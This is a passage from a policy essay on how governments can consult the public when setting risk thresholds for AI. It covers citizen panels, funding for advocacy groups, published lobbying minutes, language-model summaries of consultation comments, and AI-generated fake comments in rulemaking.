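The panel had less to offer on how much risk to allow. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes the panel's messages as a general direction, not technical recommendations. The panel also finished too late to affect the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The organisers presented the results to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024, four days after the Council gave the Act its final approval. It is unclear whether the messages changed any other policy.

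Sixty people are also too few to measure opinion precisely. If 55% of the population belongs to the strictest group, that group would be a minority on about 18% of randomly drawn panels of 60. The invitations are random, but people decide whether to accept, and those who will give up three weekends to discuss AI may differ from those who won't.

If organisers ask a citizens' assembly and the wider population the same survey questions, they can check whether the members were unusual to begin with and how far their views moved during the discussions. The organisers of a 2025 citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland surveyed the region's population beforehand, according to the EPFL AI Center. The Federal Statistical Office also supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex.

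### Can organisers or experts steer a mini-public?

Organizers can shape a consultation most easily through the question they ask. The Belgian panel's objectives included defining a vision for AI, which invites broad statements. A panel asked to choose between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million risk of a specified disaster would have produced an answer a regulator could use to set a threshold, but it might never have mentioned jobs.

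Organisers can also narrow the agenda with good intentions. In the Barnett study, a policy expert on the team replaced three of the ten harms that earlier participants had rated most serious overall, because other harms seemed easier for policy to address. The researchers disclosed the swap, and it made sense for their purpose, but it removed a common worry, changing job roles, before the new participants saw the list.

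Expert witnesses may sway a panel even more on AI than on familiar subjects, because few members can check what they hear. A panel may learn more about the medicines a strict threshold could delay if it hears mainly from developers, and more about biological weapons if it hears mainly from safety researchers. Organisers can reduce this influence by having people on opposing sides approve the briefing papers and by letting members call their own witnesses. They could also put the same question to several panels with different witnesses. If the answers differed by more than chance would explain, no single panel's answer would be a reliable guide to informed public opinion.

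Some advocates want neither governments nor developers to organise consultations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argue that evaluators cannot reassure a developer's rivals if the developer hires them and defines the risk thresholds they use. They propose a global citizens' assembly independent of governments and developers. That independence might make the assembly's conclusions more credible, but somebody would still have to write the question and choose the witnesses.

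### Payment for groups that lack resources

Paying public-interest groups to take part addresses the shortage of people who can check a developer's technical claims and have no financial stake in the answer. The United States tried this under a 1975 law, the Magnuson-Moss Act, which let the Federal Trade Commission cover the costs of participants in its consumer-protection rulemakings, including lawyers and expert witnesses. Applicants had to be unable to afford to take part and had to represent an interest that would otherwise go unheard. The commission could spend up to $1 million a year (roughly $6 million in today's money), and under the original law no more than a quarter could go to the businesses facing regulation.

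Critics complained that the agency was paying groups to support its own proposals, and Congress abolished the scheme in 1994. The critics had identified a real weakness, since an agency that chooses which groups to fund can favor those that agree with it.

California's utility regulator instead awards costs after a case, to groups that made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The utilities pay and recover the money from their customers. This gives groups a reason to supply useful evidence, but a small charity has to find the money first and may never get it back. The regulator also still judges whose contribution was substantial.

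For AI thresholds, a levy on developers could fund the groups, and a body outside the regulator could choose the recipients. Researchers disagree about how far officials respond to expertise, so it is unclear how much this funding would change the rules. A government could test this by funding a random half of the eligible applicants over several consultations and comparing how many of each half's requested changes the regulator adopted.

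### Direct outreach to affected people

Some people may not answer a consultation because they don't know the decision affects them. Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy drew more than 11,000 people, 35% of them in technology and 10% in health care, according to *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* by ISED, the ministry responsible. Critics of the process organised a rival "People's Consultation on AI" to reach a broader range of people, according to BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*.

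Random selection alone can leave small groups out. A group that makes up 2% of the population would get about one seat on average on a panel of 60, and has about a 30% chance of getting none. Officials can instead go to jobseekers whom software has rejected, or translators who have lost work, and ask what happened.

Governments have a reason not to leave this outreach to developers, who have other priorities. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents that recommend involving outsiders, for reasons such as sharing power and anticipating risks, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. In practice, companies mainly involved outsiders for commercial reasons, such as serving customers better or complying with the law. Most of the sample came from an online recruitment platform, so the results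 may not describe the largest developers.

The main difficulty for thresholds is deciding who counts as affected. The affected groups are fairly clear for discrimination in hiring, but an engineered pandemic could kill anyone, so no group has a special claim to speak about it. Officials also choose whom to visit, and may prefer groups that are easy to find or already agree with them.

### Publication of meetings with drafters

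Publishing the minutes of every meeting with the drafters, along with the documents handed over, would reduce the advantage of private access. If a developer told the drafters that no qualified evaluators exist, an evaluator could read the minutes and reply before the next draft. Participants in the EU code could not do this.

The US Federal Communications Commission requires anyone who makes an oral presentation to its decision-makers during most rulemakings to file a summary, normally within two business days. The European Commission publishes a list of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, but the list gives only names and topics, so rivals have little to respond to.

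Developers can fairly object to publishing details of meetings that cover security flaws or dangerous test results. Drafters could withhold those details and still publish who attended, what they asked for and their general reasons. It is harder to stop people from moving the real conversation to a phone call or a conference dinner. Publication also takes up everyone's time, and a small group may not have the staff to read hundreds of summaries, so publication works better alongside funding than as a replacement for it.

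### Written responses to comments

Officials can publish a list of the main requests, say which they accepted and explain why. This would help respondents see what happened to their suggestions, which they cannot do in many AI consultations. It would also give officials a reason to read comments properly, since any weak explanation would be public.

A panel of 150 randomly selected citizens finished discussing the EU's long-term budget in May 2025. On its web page *Citizens help shape the EU's long-term budget*, the European Commission lists examples of how its July proposal reflected their recommendations and says that their insights "profoundly shaped" it. The examples show that the proposal matched some of what the panel wanted, but the Commission may already have planned the same measures. A list of rejected recommendations would be more informative, because officials have less incentive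 to publish one.

Officials can also write a response to justify a decision they have already made. Complying with a legal duty to answer everything is slow, which matters for a technology that changes every few months. A lighter duty might require officials to answer only distinct arguments and to say whether each accepted comment changed an estimate of the risk or the level of risk they were willing to allow. Observers of past consultations have seldom been able to tell these two kinds of change apart.

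### Using language models to read comments

Canada's consultation collected about 64,600 answers to 26 questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the ministry used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to read the answers and identify common themes. This reduced many months of work to a few weeks, but all four companies had a stake in the strategy. Their stake is a good reason to let outsiders repeat the analysis, though it doesn't show that the analysis favoured them.

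The law professor Michael Geist tried something similar with the 32 public reports from the government's expert group. His *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that the official summary softened the experts' disagreements, particularly over how quickly to regulate. Geist used ChatGPT and Perplexity for the comparison, so it partly compares one machine summary with another. The softening may also have come from officials, who wrote cautious summaries long before they had language models. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* describes another check, a count of keywords in the public's answers, and reports that the ministry had put the full data file online.

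Scoring comments is riskier than summarising them, because an official who kept only the well-argued comments would lose many plain refusals to accept the risk. In an experiment separate from the government's own analysis, Tim Meyers, an engineer at Microsoft, ran the 10,000 comments on the US AI Action Plan through language models in about 90 minutes. Many individuals' comments scored very low for factual accuracy and quality of argument in early tests, so Meyers added a score for passion to avoid screening them out (Meyers, 2025, *Listening at Scale*).

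Having staff read a random sample of comments is a useful check on a model's summary, but it can easily miss an argument that only one person makes. If the model misreads 1.5% of 10,000 comments, staff who read 200 of them have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if only one comment explains why a safety test doesn't work, the sample has a 2% chance of including it. Publishing the comments lets the people who wrote them check the summary for their own arguments and complain if they are missing.

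Using AI to review comments may also create legal risks. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former US officials have warned that courts could overturn federal actions associated with AI. If an agency relied on a model that missed a significant objection, it would have failed to consider that objection.

### AI-generated and fake comments

Fake comments are older than chatbots. In 2017 the FCC received more than 20 million comments on repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, attribute them largely to a bot-farm scheme. New York's attorney general found fakes on both sides. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and one college student submitted 7.7 million against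 it.

Language models make it easier to word each message differently, so duplicates are harder to spot. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality agency was considering fees on gas heaters, which it expected to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths as part of a wider plan. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy, and the board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. When the agency asked a small sample of the people named on the comments to confirm their messages, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. These figures come from *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology.

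The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. Even if the five people who replied were typical, the share of fakes could be from about 15% to 95%. How the campaign used AI is also unclear. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and the campaign's organiser said almost 40 local governments opposed the plan. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked for a formal investigation, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

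California has since changed its law through an act that the governor approved on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The act forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency, and specifies that AI systems do not count as members of the public. People can still use AI to help with their own comments as long as they do not send unusually many.

Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that it would hinder participation and do little about fraud, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Legislators adopted the committee's proposal to protect people's own use of AI. The objection about fraud still has some force, because the act lets agencies use tools that detect AI-written text, but these cannot show whether the named person agreed to send it. The tools might flag a letter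 that a chatbot wrote from points dictated by a resident with a disability, and miss one that a fraudster copied by hand.

Someone can also inflate a count without writing any comments. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file on the main US comment website could say it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its total. Researchers tested this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, report that the government no longer asks for this number but has not corrected the old totals. One aircraft maintenance order still shows 656,575 comments received and 4 posted.

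Organisers can cheaply estimate how many commenters are genuine by emailing a random sample of them, if enough reply. Stricter identity checks would stop more fakes but could deter people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a developer's employee reporting a flawed safety test. Choosing panel members at random avoids much of the problem of fake commenters because the organisers decide whom to ask, so sending 20,000 messages would not get anyone a seat on a panel of 60.

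AI could also make participation fairer. A tenant or a small charity can now use it to work through a 300-page proposal that once required a lawyer. Large companies have the same tools and better data, so the gap may not close, but more people can at least write objections in a form that officials have to answer.

### Matching the design to the judgement

| Design | Technical judgements | Judgements about acceptable risk |
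|---|---|---|
| Random-sample survey | Little use | Best for counting how many people accept a given level |
| Mini-public | Members can question experts but not replace them | Best for learning which harms people would include and why they accept or refuse a risk |
| Paid public-interest groups | Best for checking developers' tests and estimates | Can make a strong case, but not show how many people agree |
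| Direct outreach | Can show how a system works in practice | Best for finding harms that fall on particular groups |
| Published meetings | Let other experts correct false claims | Show who asked for a looser or stricter limit |
| Written response | Shows which evidence changed an estimate | Makes officials defend the level they chose |

For the hypothetical rule with a limit of 1 in 10,000, officials could first ask a mini-public which disasters to cover and what benefits might justify the risk. They could then survey a random sample of people about several limits, including stricter ones than officials had in mind. Developers, paid groups and other experts could use the comment period to debate how the assessor should estimate the risk. In the United States, the mini-public would need to report before the agency published its proposal, while the choice of harms was still open.
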